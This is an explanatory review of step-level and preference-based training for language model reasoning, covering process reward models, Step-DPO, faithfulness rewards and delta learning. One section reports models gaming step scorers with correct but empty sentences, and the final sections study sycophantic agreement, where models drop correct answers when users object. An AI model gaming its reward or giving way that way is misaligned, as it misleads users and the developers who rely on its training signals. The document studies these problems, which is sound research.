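Process supervision gives feedback on each step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Human annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution from the model, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

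A process reward model learned from these labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. An outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end with the right answer, so its training required only an answer key. In every run below, the language model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People then checked the steps of solutions with right answers.

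| Training | Picked by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

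Training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers as SFT, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The step labels themselves added little, since the outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model. The last column is also noisy. Its 19.8% is midway between 7.9%, which counts only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors that at least one rater saw.

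The outcome reward model did well because it had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to make the final answer wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect by rewarding a model only for judging final outcomes correctly, which also makes it better at checking steps.

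Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much clearer advantage for step labels. They list three differences from the earlier study: a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH benchmark) and far more human feedback. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, about 80 times as many as in the earlier study. The resulting process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

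However, the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's dataset was about ten times larger, while the human labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions chosen for being convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of the human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. This comparison controls for the difference in data, though the labels came from a model that had learned from human step labels.

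Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and graded the choices by final answer. Their result shows that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging solutions, but not whether training a language model with that reward model improves its reasoning.

### Preferring one step to another

Step-DPO, from Lai and colleagues, applies process supervision to preference pairs. It finds the first wrong step, keeps the correct steps before it as context, and trains the model to prefer a correct next step to the wrong one. In the bakery problem, the context is the question $x$ with steps $s_1$ and $s_2$. The chosen step $s_3^w$ is "A fifth of 50 is 10", and the rejected step $s_3^l$ is "A fifth of 50 is 15". The loss for this pair is

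$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_3^w \mid x, s_1, s_2)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s_3^w \mid x, s_1, s_2)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_3^l \mid x, s_1, s_2)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s_3^l \mid x, s_1, s_2)} \right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the right step a log-probability of −3 and the wrong one −2, and training changes these to −2.5 and −4.5. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the value used for most of the models, the margin is 0.4 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 1.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.263. The loss does not include the probabilities of steps 1 and 2, and it does not use steps 4 and 5 at all.

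Step-DPO can still suffer from likelihood displacement, especially when the two versions of a step are as alike as these.

The pairs came from problems with known answers. The model solved them in numbered steps, and a program kept the solutions with wrong answers. People or GPT-4 then found the first mistake in each solution. The model restarted from the steps before the mistake and wrote several continuations. When one reached the right answer, its first step became a candidate for the chosen step. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, so people or GPT-4 could also filter these candidates. The process produced about 10,000 pairs.

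Qwen2-7B improved more when trained on its own corrected steps than on corrections by GPT-4. Its score on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% with its own corrections but only to 55.1% with GPT-4's, which Qwen2-7B was much less likely to generate itself.

Lai and colleagues also compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 training examples for each. An answer key supplied the scores on MATH:

| Model | After SFT | DPO | Step-DPO |
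|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The smaller model's lead over DPO could easily be chance, while the larger model's is more convincing. Training on all 10,000 pairs raised the larger model's score to 64.7% but left the smaller one's at 55.8%. Results on competition problems were mixed. One 72-billion-parameter model went from 1 to 3 correct answers out of 30 on the AIME, and another went from 5 to 4.

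Ordinary DPO was also a fairly weak baseline for Step-DPO. Pang and colleagues had obtained much larger gains from whole-solution pairs by adding a likelihood term to the loss. They needed only an answer key to build their pairs, whereas Step-DPO requires finding each mistake.

### Scoring steps by what happens next

Later methods estimate each step's value from final answers, which avoids the work of reading solutions. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes tree search, which explores many continuations from each step, as a common way to make these estimates.

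Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step but one. They also regard it as a way of building data more than a new method, because its loss is still DPO's. Full-Step-DPO trains on whole solutions but gives each step its own weight, based on a score $r_i$ from an automatically trained scorer. For the steps of a rejected solution, the weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

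where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the scores matter. Low-scoring steps therefore get most of the downward push. For a chosen solution the minus signs disappear, so high-scoring steps get most of the upward push.

Suppose the scores for the bakery solution equal the chances in the table and $\gamma$ is 5. Steps 1 and 2, which are sound, then receive only 1.5% and 0.7% of the push. Step 3, which contains the mistake, receives 23.6%, while steps 4 and 5 receive 35.2% and 38.9%. The chance of success stays low after a mistake, so the method can push harder on the mistake's consequences than on the mistake itself.

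Estimating these chances carefully would take several fresh continuations from every step. With 32 five-step solutions and eight continuations per step, that means 1,280 continuations per problem. Xu and colleagues instead sampled 32 solutions and labelled every step 1 if its solution reached the right answer and 0 if it didn't. Uesato and colleagues used the same labels for their outcome reward model. In the bakery solution, even "5 × 12 = 60" gets a 0, and the scorer has to learn from other solutions that this step is correct.

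Xu and colleagues report that Full-Step-DPO consistently beat DPO and Step-DPO with four base models. They used the same problems as Step-DPO but built 16 pairs from each, so part of the gain may come from the extra pairs.

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restarts a solution after its critical step, the one that most raises the chance of a right answer. In the bakery solution, step 1 raises it by 5 points and step 2 by 15, so the method keeps both steps and has the model write new continuations. A successful continuation and a failed one form a pair for ordinary DPO. Here the restart falls just before the mistake. If step 1 had raised the chance more than step 2, the method would have restarted one step earlier, so it finds decisive steps, which are not necessarily wrong ones. Yu and colleagues report gains on seven datasets with five training algorithms. Restarting at random steps worked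 less well, which suggests that the choice of step matters.

The multi-level method of Xiong and colleagues separates planning from execution. Before each step, a small add-on to the model writes a short description of what the step should achieve, and the main model then writes out the working. Both parts train on step-level preference pairs, with new pairs in each round. To compare two candidates for the same step, the method estimates the chance of a correct final answer after each, using eight continuations. It keeps the pair only if one candidate's chance is at least about 1.5 times the other's, which filters out differences that could be noise.

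### A useful step can be invalid

These scores measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether it is valid. A correct first step will score close to zero if the model can't finish the problem, and a false step can score well if the model usually recovers from it or if the error doesn't affect the result.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a false step that still leads to the right answer. A model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice on each outing. It correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the 6 and got the right answer, 12. Continuations from that sentence would probably also reach 12, so an outcome-based score would reward the false step.

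The distinction between a valid step and one that leads to the right answer can disappear when researchers reuse a method. For Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues had people or GPT-4 judge whether a step was correct. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a version of Step-DPO as a baseline, but counts a step as correct if it is consistent with the right final answer across at least eight sampled completions. Human labels don't always measure validity alone either. Uesato and colleagues' annotators also marked a step as a major mistake if the solution could not succeed without undoing it.

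The two standards mostly agree on multi-step arithmetic but agree less on yes-or-no questions. The experiments with Full-Step-DPO and the multi-level method measured final answers, so their gains are not evidence that the steps became more valid.

### Rewarding steps that agree with a source or with known facts

When a model answers from a supplied passage, a checker can compare each sentence of its reasoning with the passage, without using the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only the answer can miss many errors in the reasoning. On questions about news articles, a language model judged 67% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to be faithful to the article, but only 6% of the small model's reasoning traces had no unfaithful sentences. Many of the unfaithful sentences had little to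 do with the answer, but even counting only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, just 39% of traces were free of errors.

FaithRL modifies GRPO in two ways. First, when an automatic checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the model keeps the text before it and generates the rest again, and both versions are used in training. If the original gets a reward of −1 and the revision gets 1, their shared opening averages 0, and the difference in reward applies only to the text that follows. This applies Step-DPO's idea to reinforcement learning. Second, when the final answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning receives 1 if the checker finds it faithful and −1 if it doesn't.

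The table gives averages over five sets of questions. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. A language model judged faithfulness.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO on answers | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithful answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | F1 | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
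| | F1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| | F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

During GRPO training on answers alone, the DeepSeek model's answers to the news questions became more faithful while its reasoning became less faithful. Much of FaithRL's benefit comes from the restarts. Without them, the DeepSeek model gave faithful answers only 67.2% of the time, hardly better than before training.

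*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets mistakes about facts the model knows. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems and had a much larger model find the false step in each failed solution and turn it into a separate question. In about two-thirds of the failures, the small model had made a factual error in its reasoning but answered the separate question correctly, so something in the surrounding text had caused the error.

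SSC-GRPO looks for these errors by comparing each step with the model's other sampled solutions to the same problem. The model itself judges whether each of those solutions supports the step, contradicts it or does neither, and solutions with right answers count four times as much as those with wrong ones. The GRPO update then treats steps with above-average support up to 20% more favourably. After training, the share of problems that failed because of a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%.

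Across seven tests of mathematics and hallucination, SSC-GRPO scored 1.7 to 3.5 points above GRPO and 1.0 to 1.8 above the next-best method. But more than half of the largest lead over the next-best method comes from only two extra problems out of 30 on one AIME paper. Like the consistency scorer that Tian and colleagues used, the method can treat a repeated misconception as fact. The model's own verdicts can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 rejected about a quarter of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct reported.

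Step-level supervision may help less with long factual answers. Wang and colleagues found that supervising the reasoning did little to improve such answers in their 2025 experiments with rewards for declining to answer. One possible reason is that most claims in a biography don't depend on earlier ones, so an early error causes fewer later errors than it would in a calculation.

### Gaming the step scorer

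Rewarding each step gives a model more opportunities to exploit a flawed judge. Nie and colleagues found that their model could collect rewards by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. They introduced separate penalties for sentences that closely repeat an earlier one and for repeated phrases. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better.

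*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to step scorers being learned models, which brings back a weakness that checked answers had removed. It proposes checking individual steps with programs instead, and notes that some researchers now train step scorers with formal verification tools, which can confirm a deduction mechanically. Step scorers may also fail on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing scorers usually did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

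Offline Step-DPO is less exposed to gaming, because the judge labels the pairs before training starts.

### Do the gains survive at equal cost?

Xiong and colleagues offer the broadest comparison with equal amounts of training data. They gave three models the same initial SFT, then trained them with each method. The scores are average final-answer accuracies on two mathematics tests, one science test and one logic test.

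| Model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Multi-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO beat DPO by 5.8 to 7.5 points, far more than in the original experiments, but it only matched GRPO, which used only a reward for the final answer. Targeting steps therefore made up for a weakness of whole-solution pairs but gave no advantage over online training on checked answers. The multi-level method scored higher than both, and its step-level pairs were important to that result. Replacing them with ordinary DPO lowered the Llama model's average from 66.1 to 55.3.

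Methods trained on the same amount of data can use different amounts of computing. For each problem, the multi-level method compares two candidates at four steps and runs eight continuations from each candidate, which makes 64 continuations just to label the pairs. Xiong and colleagues reduced the computing by having a smaller model write the continuations for two of the four comparisons. SSC-GRPO is also more than 40% slower per training step than GRPO, which might have closed some of the gap if it had trained for the same amount of time.

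FaithRL comes closest to a comparison at equal compute. It sampled as many traces as GRPO, and training Qwen3-1.7B took 29.3 GPU hours against GRPO's 35.6 because the model generated far less text. But the two methods also rewarded different things. Targeting is better tested by comparing FaithRL with FSPO, the method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, which averages the scores of individual steps into one score for the whole trace. FaithRL's rate of faithful answers was 10 percentage points higher than FSPO's with the DeepSeek model, but less than 2 points higher with either Qwen3 model.

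## Do models learn from right answers or from better reasoning?

When a preference pair has one right and one wrong answer, the answers differ in more than correctness. The right answer usually has sounder steps, and if different models wrote the two answers, they also differ in length, layout and habits that nobody meant to teach. DPO can learn from any of these differences. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by training on pairs in which neither answer is good, or in which the wrong answer is the chosen one.

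### How two weak answers can improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can improve by learning from the quality gap, or delta, between two answers, even if it could already write better answers than either. Under this hypothesis, SFT on the chosen answers would not help the model, because they are no better than its own, but preference training on the pairs would.

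The first experiment tested the idea on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count, and treated more headings as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, while using pairs with three headings on both sides hardly changed it. The pairs that preferred three headings to two had taught the model to write more headings, but not to stop at three.

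The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of the open model Tülu 3 from before its preference training. For 271,000 prompts, Tülu 3's developers had collected answers, many from models with about 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them for roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. The first four scores in the table are percentages based on answer keys.

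| Model | MATH | GSM8K | PopQA | TruthfulQA | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 66.2 | 15.4 | 46.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.1 | 77.7 | 15.7 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 29.6 | 46.8 | 57.2 |
| After DPO, 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| After DPO, 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 31.7 | 57.7 | 63.4 |
| After DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 42.6 | 84.2 | 30.3 | 56.1 | 63.0 |

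The cheaper preference pairs worked as well as the more expensive ones. Although Qwen 2.5 3B was weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, it scored twice as high on MATH, so some of the gain there may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models give cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 66.2%, but training the student to prefer its answers over the 0.5B model's raised the student's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. Factual recall changed much less. The student already answered about twice as many PopQA questions correctly as its teachers, and its score rose by at most 2 points.

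Model size was a noisy label, but it worked about as well as GPT-4o's preferences. The two agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the best dataset gave an average score of 62.9 when relabelled with GPT-4o, compared with 63.4 when labelled by size.

Geng and colleagues trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o scoring a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the paired models' average scores widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. Both took the chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another strong model, with 32 or 14 billion parameters. During that training, the student became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. It may have been learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

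### Why imitating the better answer can fail

SFT trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, so training a strong model on weaker answers lowers the quality of its answers towards theirs. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs from weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the same contrast in reasoning models. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the score on every test in the comparison, but DPO with those answers preferred over ones from Qwen3-0.6B led to large gains in mathematics and code.

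Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model there is a list of numbers, or vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. On average, preference training moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the vector of the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and $\theta_r$ is that of the weaker teacher.

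Here is an invented example in which the correct vector is (1, 0, 0):

| | Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 80% |
| Chosen teacher | (0.40, 0, 0.92) | 63% |
| Rejected teacher | (0.10, 0, 0.99) | 53% |
| Student plus chosen teacher | (1.20, 0.60, 0.92) | 76% |
| Student plus the teachers' difference | (1.10, 0.60, −0.07) | 84% |

Adding the chosen teacher's vector to the student, which roughly approximates imitation, also adds that teacher's large error in the third number. Both teachers share this error, so subtracting one teacher's vector from the other's cancels most of it, and the difference moves the student in the right direction.

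The subtraction can also make the student's own error worse if the teachers differ mainly in the second number, where that error lies. The proof shows that this is rare when there are thousands of numbers and the teachers' errors point in random directions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers would improve the student once the vectors have more than 2,000 numbers. The proof explains how delta learning can succeed, but it can't be used to predict which pairs of language models will work, because language models learn from similar text and their errors aren't random.

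Later experiments support both the method and this caution. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on answers to GSM8K problems from three pairs of smaller models. Its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 72.5% to between 73.3% and 77.2%, depending on the pair. In a separate experiment on answering questions with a search tool, pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of search models, lowered the trained model's score.

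Sun and colleagues also checked the labels against the answer keys. Across all their pairs of models, exactly one of the two answers was right in only 18% to 24% of cases, and in most of the others both were wrong. When exactly one answer to a reasoning problem was right, the larger model had written it only two-thirds of the time. The data therefore contained only a weak preference for right answers over wrong ones.

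### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is a better attempt than one of length 11. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn from pairs of wrong answers like these when no correct answer is available.

They collected wrong answers to four kinds of task, and GPT-4o graded each from 0 to 5 without seeing the solution. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest grade differences, GPT-4o's ranking matched a measure based on the true answer, such as route length, 70.9% of the time. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per run. The table shows its accuracy against the answer keys when all the pairs came from its own answers.

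| Task | Before | GPT-4o's wrong-over-wrong pairs | Right-over-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in linked facts | 55.5% | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 29.2% | 15.3% |

On the remaining task, writing biographies, the average factual precision of imperfect answers rose from 53% to 68%. FActScore measured the precision and GPT-4o provided the labels, so the improvement does not depend on using one scorer for both.

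Each test set had about 60 questions or fewer, so the gains of one to three points could easily be chance. The result on shortest routes is harder to dismiss because accuracy doubled, even though the training data contained no correct routes. A method for finding shorter routes on one network, such as comparing more alternatives, also helps on other networks, but learning to prefer one wrong fact over another doesn't give a model a similar way to find the right one. That may be why right-over-wrong pairs worked so much better for filling in facts.

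Other results complicate the idea that the model was learning to be less wrong. When Yao and colleagues used the true route lengths to label the pairs, accuracy on shortest routes rose only to 18.2%, well below the 29.2% reached with GPT-4o's imperfect labels. Across the tasks, they found no clear link between label accuracy and how much the model's accuracy improved. GPT-4o's pairs also had unusually large gaps in grade, so the two answers in a pair may have differed in clarity or method as well as route length.

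### Rating the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried to measure what the quality gap consists of in mathematics. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate reasoning traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and averaged five ratings of each trace:

- factuality, meaning that the trace uses the numbers and conditions in the problem and doesn't invent others;
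- strategy coherence, meaning that the overall plan suits the problem;
- step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the ones before it;
- computational precision, meaning that the arithmetic and algebra contain no mistakes;
- relevance, which they call signal-to-noise, meaning that the trace has little repetition or digression.

Factuality here means using the information in the problem faithfully. It doesn't measure knowledge of the world, so the results have little bearing on whether a model will invent details in a biography.

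In every experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on up to 16,500 mathematics problems. They first compared two sources of preference pairs. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers, and each pair had a verified right answer as the chosen one and a wrong answer as the rejected one. In the other, the chosen answers came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, and neither was checked for correctness. SFT on the chosen answers helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but hurt when they came from s1-7B. DPO helped in both cases, by similar amounts.

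They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and took the chosen ones from stronger and stronger models. The table shows how much higher, on average, the judge rated the chosen traces than the rejected ones.

| Source of chosen traces | Factuality | Strategy coherence | Step coherence | Computational precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
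| s1-14B | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| s1-32B | 1.71 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 1.77 | 1.81 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 1.34 |

As the gaps widened, the student's results on mathematics barely changed, perhaps because it was already good at the subject. Its results on science and programming, which weren't in the training data, improved steadily. Lee and colleagues conclude that the wider gap in reasoning quality explains these gains. Their evidence is a correlation, and it can't isolate the cause because all five gaps grew together and a larger model's traces also differ from a small model's in ways the judge didn't rate.

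### Does the chosen answer have to be right?

The most direct test used traces from one model, Nemotron-4B, on the same 3,500 problems. Lee and colleagues built four sets of preference pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong answers, and trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Its average score on the mathematics tests rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the score most, and training on pairs of wrong answers raised it least, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones improved it.

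This result undermines the assumption that DPO in mathematics works mainly by teaching a model which final answers are correct. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. The reversed pairs are also hard to reconcile with that argument, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain worse reasoning than one that ends in a right answer. A model trained to prefer the wrong answers should therefore have learned worse reasoning too. Lee and colleagues give no ratings of the reasoning in these pairs. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a similar test, training the student to prefer a smaller model's answers to its own, the student got worse.

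Something common to all four sets may have produced most of the gain. A run with randomly assigned labels would show how much the model improves from any DPO training on these traces. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which may have given trained models a small advantage over the untrained one. These details matter because the effects are small, at 0.8 to 1.9 points, and were measured on a single student.

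The science results weakly suggest that the rejected answer matters more than the chosen one. The two sets in which the rejected answer was wrong gave 57.3% and 57.1%, while the two in which it was right gave 56.7% and 56.6%. Learning to avoid flawed work may carry over to new subjects better than learning to copy good work, but a difference of about half a point is too small to establish this.

### Choosing pairs by step coherence

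If large differences in reasoning quality cause the gains, a developer could keep only the pairs with the largest differences. Lee and colleagues tried this on 16,500 pairs in which the s1-32B response was preferred to the s1-3B response. For each of the five qualities, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in that quality.

The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the easier mathematics tests and 2.3 points on the harder ones. Sets of 5,000 pairs roughly matched the full set, and on the harder tests they all came within 0.65 points of its 60% accuracy. Step coherence was the most consistent criterion, giving the best or nearly the best result at most sizes and on most tests.

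It is less certain that step coherence in particular matters. Of the 1,000 pairs with the widest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for strategy coherence, so the two criteria selected nearly the same data. A very wide gap may also mean only that the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning broke down completely, which would lower several ratings at once. Lee and colleagues report no run on 5,000 random pairs, so part of the result may be that 16,500 pairs were more than necessary to train the student.

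Selection could also easily use more computing than it saves in training, because rating both traces in 16,500 pairs five times takes 165,000 calls to a 120-billion-parameter judge. The tests checked only final answers, so they can't show whether the student's own steps became more coherent. That would require rating its traces before and after training, preferably with a different judge.

### When the writer's habits give away the label

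Using one model for every chosen answer and another for every rejected answer creates a problem that larger datasets don't solve. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit more common in one of the two models helps to predict the label. If the chosen model shows the habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, someone who looked only at that habit could identify the chosen answer with accuracy

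$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time, however many pairs there are. DPO can therefore lower its loss by teaching the student to use bullet points, without improving the content.

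Real pairs contained strong clues of this sort. Answers from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a dataset built from many models and ranked by a language-model judge, the chosen answer was longer only 55% of the time. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, perfectly separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones for one pair of models.

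Curci and colleagues also found that these pairs trained students poorly. The judge-ranked dataset raised OLMo-2-1B-SFT's average on four tests by 4.8 points, but the same dataset with answers from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points. This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose single pair matched the judge-ranked data for two larger students. The two groups used different teachers as well as different students, and Curci and colleagues did not retest the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. Delta learning evidently depends on the choice of models, and nobody can yet predict which choice will work.

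When nine models supplied the answers and the labels were based on each model's general test scores, three of four student models did better than with single pairs, by 0.4 to 1.2 points on average, but still worse than with the judge-ranked data.

### Learning to give way from neutral pairs

A fixed pair of teachers can also pass on a habit that doesn't appear in their answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicted the answer. They defined the rate of sycophantic agreement as the share of cases in which the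 model switched to a wrong answer.

The rate for OLMo-3-7B was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. The DPO data contained 260,000 preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, the delta-learning pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on the judged pairs alone gave 21%. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 35% according to the main text, or 38% in the detailed results. Training on the delta-learning pairs with their labels reversed gave 0.6%.

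However, reversing the labels does not solve the problem. The reversed model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer.

A preference for agreeable answers among human labellers can't explain the rise, because no person labelled these pairs. Blank and colleagues also found no examples in the data of a model abandoning a correct answer when the user corrected a fact. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of these. They also had another language model, Sonnet 5, rate how far each answer endorsed the user's position. Agreement was slightly more common in the rejected answers (6.4%) than in the chosen ones (5.9%).

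### Predicting the student's rate from its teachers

The two teachers did behave differently outside the dataset. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Blank and colleagues found that the log ratio of the teachers' rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, predicts how often the student gives way.

The formula follows from what DPO tries to fit. If teacher $C$ writes every chosen answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

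$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

An answer that $C$ is ten times as likely to write as $R$ therefore has a reward of 2.3, even if both rarely write it. DPO makes such answers more likely relative to the student's starting point, and the increase need not stop at the chosen teacher's rate. This would explain how a student could give in more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B, much as the earlier model went far beyond three headings. The ratio of the two rates is a rough substitute for the ratio of probabilities in this formula.

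Blank and colleagues trained students on 15 pairs of teachers, each from a single model family. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. These are some of the results, for a student that started at 12.5%:

| Chosen teacher and its rate | Rejected teacher and its rate | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
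| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | 0.7 | 29.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 46.4% | OLMo-2-32B, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, 5.3% | Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B, 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 24.2% | Llama-3.1-8B, 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

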